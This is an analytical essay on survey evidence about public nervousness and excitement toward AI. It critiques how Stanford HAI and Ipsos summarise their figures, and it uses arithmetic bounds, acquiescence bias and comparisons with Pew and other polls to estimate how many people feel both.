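According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, optimism and anxiety about AI are both rising. "Optimism" here means agreement that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. In the 30 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both 2024 and 2025, that agreement rose by 1.6 points and nervousness by 2.0, which supports the direction of the claim for that one year. Excitement didn't rise, and by 2026 the increase in nervousness had disappeared.

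Stanford HAI overstates the rise in optimism, however. It reports an increase from 55% to 59%, while Ipsos published 56% for 2025. The AI Index includes Chinese results that Ipsos supplied separately, but they can't explain the gap, because the average would have reached only 57% even if every Chinese respondent had agreed.

Including China changes which feeling comes first. In the 30 countries that Ipsos published for 2025, nervousness was narrowly ahead, at 52.5% against 52.1% before rounding. Stanford HAI has excitement ahead, at 53% against 52%. Adding China to the Ipsos countries produces Stanford HAI's averages, whether we use China's 2024 shares (34% nervous, 80% excited) or its 2026 shares (40% and 83%). China's inclusion is also a better explanation than rounding for why nervousness is 52% in the AI Index and 53% in the Ipsos results. Neither lead is worth a headline, because adding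 or removing one country reverses it.

Stanford HAI also highlights India, where nervousness rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, more than anywhere else. India accounts for nearly a quarter of that year's rise in the 30-country average. But the share of Indians who disagreed that AI products make them nervous fell by only 6 points. The share who gave neither answer fell by the other 8 points, from 18% to 10%, and some of the people who gave neither answer in 2024 may already have been nervous.

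Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2025) gave a more positive summary of the previous year's survey, describing the world as growing "cautiously optimistic" because agreement about AI's benefits had risen since the first wave in 18 of 26 countries. But nervousness had risen in 24 of the same 26.

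## How many people feel both

In announcing its 2026 results, Ipsos said that "increasingly, it's the same people feeling both" excitement and nervousness about AI. Later in the announcement, it said more cautiously that this happens "in many cases". The "Wonder and Worry" label doesn't clarify the claim, since it could describe either one person with mixed feelings or a divided public.

The announcement doesn't give the share of people who agree with both statements. In 2025 Ipsos supported the idea that the same people feel both with a different survey, Ipsos Global Trends. A majority there agreed that technology is needed to solve the world's problems, and a majority of "the exact same people" agreed that technological progress is "destroying our lives". This does compare individuals' answers, but the questions were about technology in general, and a person could agree with the first while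 thinking of vaccines and the second while thinking of social media. A majority of a majority can also be little more than a quarter of all respondents.

### Three ways to reach 50/50

Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 50 are nervous about AI products and 50 are excited.

- They could be the same 50 people. Half the group is then ambivalent, and the other half feels neither emotion.
- They could be different people, so that the group consists of two camps and nobody feels both.
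- Hardly anyone may feel much at all. People pick "somewhat agree" or "somewhat disagree" more or less at random, and about 25 of them happen to agree with both statements.

The 2026 announcement describes the first group, but elsewhere Ipsos uses language that fits the second. Ipsos's *From Passive Recipients to Active Architects* (2026) refers to a "global split" between enthusiasm and caution, and Ipsos wrote in its British report that the world is "almost evenly split" between excitement and nervousness. The third group is hard to detect because Ipsos's charts of the two feelings combine mild and strong agreement.

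### What the totals can prove

The published totals set limits on the overlap. In India in 2026, 63% were nervous and 79% were excited. Only 37% were not nervous, so even if all of them were excited, the other 42% of the sample who were excited must also have been nervous. In general, the overlap is at least the nervous share plus the excited share minus 100 (or zero, if that is negative), and at most the smaller of the two shares. Similar limits apply to the share of people who agree with neither statement.

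| Country, 2026 | Agree with both | Agree with neither |
|---|---|---|
| India | 42–63% | 0–21% |
| Thailand | 38–61% | 0–23% |
| Malaysia | 24–53% | 0–29% |
| China | 23–40% | 0–17% |
| Australia | 3–36% | 0–33% |
| United States | 0–33% | 3–36% |
| Japan | 0–31% | 22–53% |
| Israel | 0–30% | 31–61% |

If people answered sincerely, feeling both is common in India and Thailand. Sampling error could shift the minimum share who feel both in Thailand by about 7 points, which would still leave it far above zero, but Australia's 3% minimum could easily be zero. The United States totals are equally consistent with nobody feeling both and with every excited person also being nervous.

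The global averages of 50% and 51% add up to 101%, so the overlap must be at least 1%, though rounding could remove even that. Calculating the limits for each country and then averaging them gives a narrower range, roughly 8% to 42% in 2026. The range is narrower because Canadians who are only nervous no longer offset Indians who feel both in the calculation.

For the 30 countries surveyed in 2025, the range is 9% to 45%. If excited people in each country were as likely as anyone else to be nervous, the overlap would have averaged 27%. It would be lower if excitement tends to calm people's nerves, so about a quarter is a reasonable guess. Ipsos has the individual answers and could replace this guess with a real figure by counting how many people agreed with both statements.

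By the same arithmetic, the share of people who feel both minus the share who agree with neither statement always equals the nervous share plus the excited share minus 100. In 2026 that averaged 1 point, so if 30% of people felt both, 29% felt neither. A headline about indifference to AI products would then have been about as accurate as the "Wonder and Worry" story of mixed feelings.

It also casts doubt on "increasingly". In the 28 countries present in every wave since 2023, the nervous and excited shares added up to about 105% in 2023 and just under 100% in 2026. If the share who feel both grew, the share who feel neither must have grown by about 5 points more. That is possible, but nothing in the totals indicates it, and the simpler reading is that fewer people feel both than in 2023.

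### Older people are less excited but no more nervous

Excitement also varies more with age than nervousness does. In the 2023 Ipsos results, the share of people who were excited fell from 64% in Generation Z to 38% among Baby Boomers, while the share who were nervous was 51% or 52% in every generation.

Baby Boomers were 26 points less excited than Generation Z but only 1 point more nervous, so nervousness is not simply the opposite of excitement. At least 15% of Generation Z must have felt both. Among Baby Boomers, the share who felt both could have been zero, and it was 10 points smaller than the share who felt neither. Compared with Generation Z, therefore, fewer Baby Boomers felt both, more felt neither, or some of each.

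In the 2026 report, people under 35 had the highest figures for both feelings, at 52% nervous and 56% excited, yet the report's summary describes the young as "less excited". That is wrong if the comparison is with older people, but it may be right if the comparison is with young people a few years ago, since excitement was high among Generation Z and Millennials in 2023. The size of any fall is uncertain because those generations don't exactly match the under-35 group and the countries in the survey have changed.

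### People who agree with everything

The main objection to estimates of how many people feel both is that some respondents agree with statements regardless of their content. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and on a pair of statements like Ipsos's it looks the same as ambivalence. A bored or polite respondent who agrees that AI products make them nervous, and then that the products make them excited, counts as feeling both.

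Many Indian respondents in 2025 probably agreed with statements regardless of their content, perhaps because most of them were talking to an interviewer. Ipsos charted ten agree-or-disagree statements that year on very different subjects, including whether AI products make people nervous, whether companies should disclose their use of AI, and whether other people can be trusted not to discriminate. Agreement with all ten was between 65% and 67% in India, but ranged from 31% to 79% in the United States. Ten separate opinions are unlikely to match as closely as India's did. The Indian answers were less uniform in 2026, when the figures for nervousness and excitement were 16 points apart, but the minimum of 42% who agreed with both is still weak evidence of real ambivalence.

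Thailand's overlap is harder to dismiss. For none of it to be real, at least 38% of Thais would have to be agreeing with statements out of habit, which seems too many. But the totals don't rule that out, because a majority of Thais agreed with each of the ten statements in 2025. The statement about nervousness had the least agreement, at 58%.

People's tendency to agree with survey statements, whatever they say, varies between countries. If Thais tend to agree and Japanese people tend not to, Thailand will look ambivalent and Japan indifferent even if they feel the same about AI. Japan and Israel are low on both feelings, so people don't agree with everything everywhere, but this does little to answer the objection.

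Indonesia's results are better evidence against the idea that people agreed with the statements by reflex. In the 2025 survey, Indonesians were the most likely to say that they understand AI (91%), that companies should disclose its use (91%) and that its benefits exceed its drawbacks (85%). If they had been agreeing by reflex, they would also have agreed that AI products make them nervous, but only 43% did, 10 points below the average.

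The results by education also suggest that acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, doesn't fully explain why people report both feelings. Acquiescence is usually more common among people with less schooling, but in the 2023 survey the nervous and excited shares added up to 113% among people with higher education and 98% among those with the least education.

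Psychologists have found signs that positive and negative attitudes to AI are separate. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) reviews this research. Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway developed a questionnaire that measures the two attitudes separately, and found that a person can score high on both. They later linked positive attitudes to trust in general and negative ones to distrust of corporations. The two attitudes would be unlikely to correlate with such different things if the scores only reflected a habit of agreeing with survey statements.

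Flanders and Nungsari also analysed provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories to a World Values Survey question about whether AI is good or bad for humanity. They sorted people into eleven groups by their broader values, leaving out their opinions of AI. In every group, between 49% and 62% of people viewed AI favourably. This is evidence against the theory that people form two camps with opposed values, since people in the same camp should agree more about AI. But the question puts good and bad on one scale, so it can't show whether any one person feels both.

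### When people have to choose

Another way to avoid acquiescence is to have people choose between two statements. In June 2023, Ipsos' *What the Future* (2023) asked 1,120 Americans to choose whether the possibilities of AI filled them with wonder or worry, and 64% chose worry and 36% wonder. In the agree-or-disagree survey weeks earlier, 63% of Americans said they were nervous and 36% said they were excited.

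The match could occur even if many people felt both, so it doesn't prove that there are two camps. Suppose 15% of Americans felt both and 16% felt neither. If each of those groups split about evenly when it had to choose, the result would again be about 64% to 36%. The same is true for any other size of overlap. Making people choose between two answers removes the problem of acquiescence, but it also prevents them from reporting mixed feelings.

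Pew Research Center's question about AI lets people answer that they are equally concerned and excited. Across 25 countries, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, found that a median of 42% chose this answer, while 34% were more concerned than excited and 16% were more excited than concerned. "Equally" was the most common answer in 15 countries, and "more excited" was the most common in none.

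The 42% is probably the most quotable evidence that many people feel both, but South Korea's results show that it is too high to use as an estimate of how many people in the Ipsos survey were both nervous and excited. Pew Research Center found that 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned and that no more than 30% of people in any country were mainly excited, so at least 54% of South Koreans chose "equally" or didn't answer. In the Ipsos survey of the same year, only 40% of South Koreans were nervous, so at most 40% could have been both nervous and excited. Unless many people didn't answer Pew's question, some of those who chose "equally" would not have agreed with both of Ipsos's statements.

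Some people who say they are equally concerned and excited may have no strong feelings either way. Others may think the answer depends on how people use AI. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, includes two relevant results. In January 2023, 46% of Americans told Monmouth University's pollsters that AI would do equal amounts of harm and good. In a 2019 survey of Americans that offered both "equal amounts" and "it depends" as answers, only 13% chose "equal amounts", while 40% chose "it depends". The questions and dates differ, but a single middle answer seems to group together people who would choose different answers if they could.

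Pew's format also makes the age pattern look different. The Ipsos figures suggest that older people worry about as much as younger people but are less excited. That alone would make them more likely to be "more concerned" than excited, as Pew found in most of the 25 countries, so Pew's result doesn't necessarily mean that they worry more.

### "Concerned" and "nervous"

The two surveys also ask about slightly different feelings. Concern can be a judgement about something that may affect only other people, while nervousness is closer to a bodily state and is mostly about oneself. A software engineer might be concerned about faked videos in an election but use AI products all day without feeling nervous.

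People do seem to separate worry about society from worry about themselves. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, a study on the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. found that participants were almost evenly split on whether AI concerned them personally, while 55% were highly concerned about its effects on society. Only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society. Pew's question about AI in daily life could cover both kinds of worry, but Ipsos's statement that products "make me nervous" is more about the personal kind.

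Fewer people report either feeling when they have to pick it from a list. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British government survey from October 2023 that asked about 1,100 adults each in Britain and the United States to choose the emotions that described how they felt about AI. "Nervous" was the most common choice, but fewer than 30% picked it in either country, compared with the 63% to 65% who agreed with Ipsos's statement that year. Only 16% chose "excited" in one country and 17% in the other, less than half of Ipsos's figures, so at most 17% could have chosen both in either country. If the survey limited how many emotions people could choose, that would explain some of the drop. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, could explain some more. So could weak feelings, since many people who would never bring up being nervous about AI products will agree that the products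 make them a bit nervous. People seem to choose "concerned" more readily, as 49% did in a YouGov poll of Americans in March 2024.

### What the mixed feelings might mean

Nervousness and excitement often go together, for example before a wedding or a first day at work. In 2025 Ipsos wrote that the near tie between them seems "incongruous or perhaps even paradoxical", but a paradox would require the same people to hold beliefs that can't both be true, and these feelings aren't beliefs. If people had said that AI products will certainly help them and certainly harm them, that would need explaining, but Ipsos didn't ask that.

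The year before, Ipsos had described people as "unsure whether to be excited or nervous", which implies that their opinions were unsettled. If so, the same person should give different answers from one month to the next, and small changes in a question should change the results a lot. The list of emotions fits the second prediction. The Monitor's published results can't be used to test the first because they are totals for each wave. The averages have moved little since 2023, but that would also happen if many individuals changed their minds in opposite directions. A survey that went back to the same people would show whether their answers change.

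A kinder reading is that people are nervous about some uses of AI and excited about others. Ipsos (2026) described Indian consumers as "both optimistic and discerning", citing their high trust in AI and their clear expectations of transparency. The 2025 results don't support that description well, because Indians' support for disclosure was the second lowest of 30 countries, and their level of agreement hardly varied from one statement to another. Across all the countries, though, there is decent evidence for the general idea. In 2025, 79% thought AI was likely to be used for online search results and only 28% were uncomfortable with it, whereas political advertising, news writing and the screening of job applicants were among the uses that made people most uncomfortable. More people expected AI to improve their own job (38%) than to make it worse (16%), but slightly more expected it to worsen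 their country's job market (35%) than to improve it (31%). Someone with all of these opinions could sensibly agree with both of Ipsos's statements, but these figures don't show whether the people who hold the opinions are the same people who feel both nervous and excited.

Ipsos sells research to companies, and the most practical conclusion it draws is a warning to them. Carmichael (2025), in *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, emphasised that people were split on whether a brand's use of AI in advertising would make them trust it more or less. In its British report, Ipsos advised businesses and policymakers to build trust through transparency and reliable benefits. The advice may be good anyway, but basing it on the share of people who are nervous assumes that nervous people hold back from using AI.

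In early 2025, Ipsos' *Americans still have a complicated relationship with AI* reported that 63% of Americans were nervous about AI and that 63% expected to use AI tools more in future. Both figures had risen over the year, and at least 26% of Americans must have been in both groups. In the 2026 Monitor, an average of 63% said they use AI tools they don't fully trust, as did 50% of Britons. That question covers use and distrust together, so there is no overlap to estimate. However, distrust isn't the same as nervousness, and people may use a tool because their employer expects it rather than because they're excited about it.
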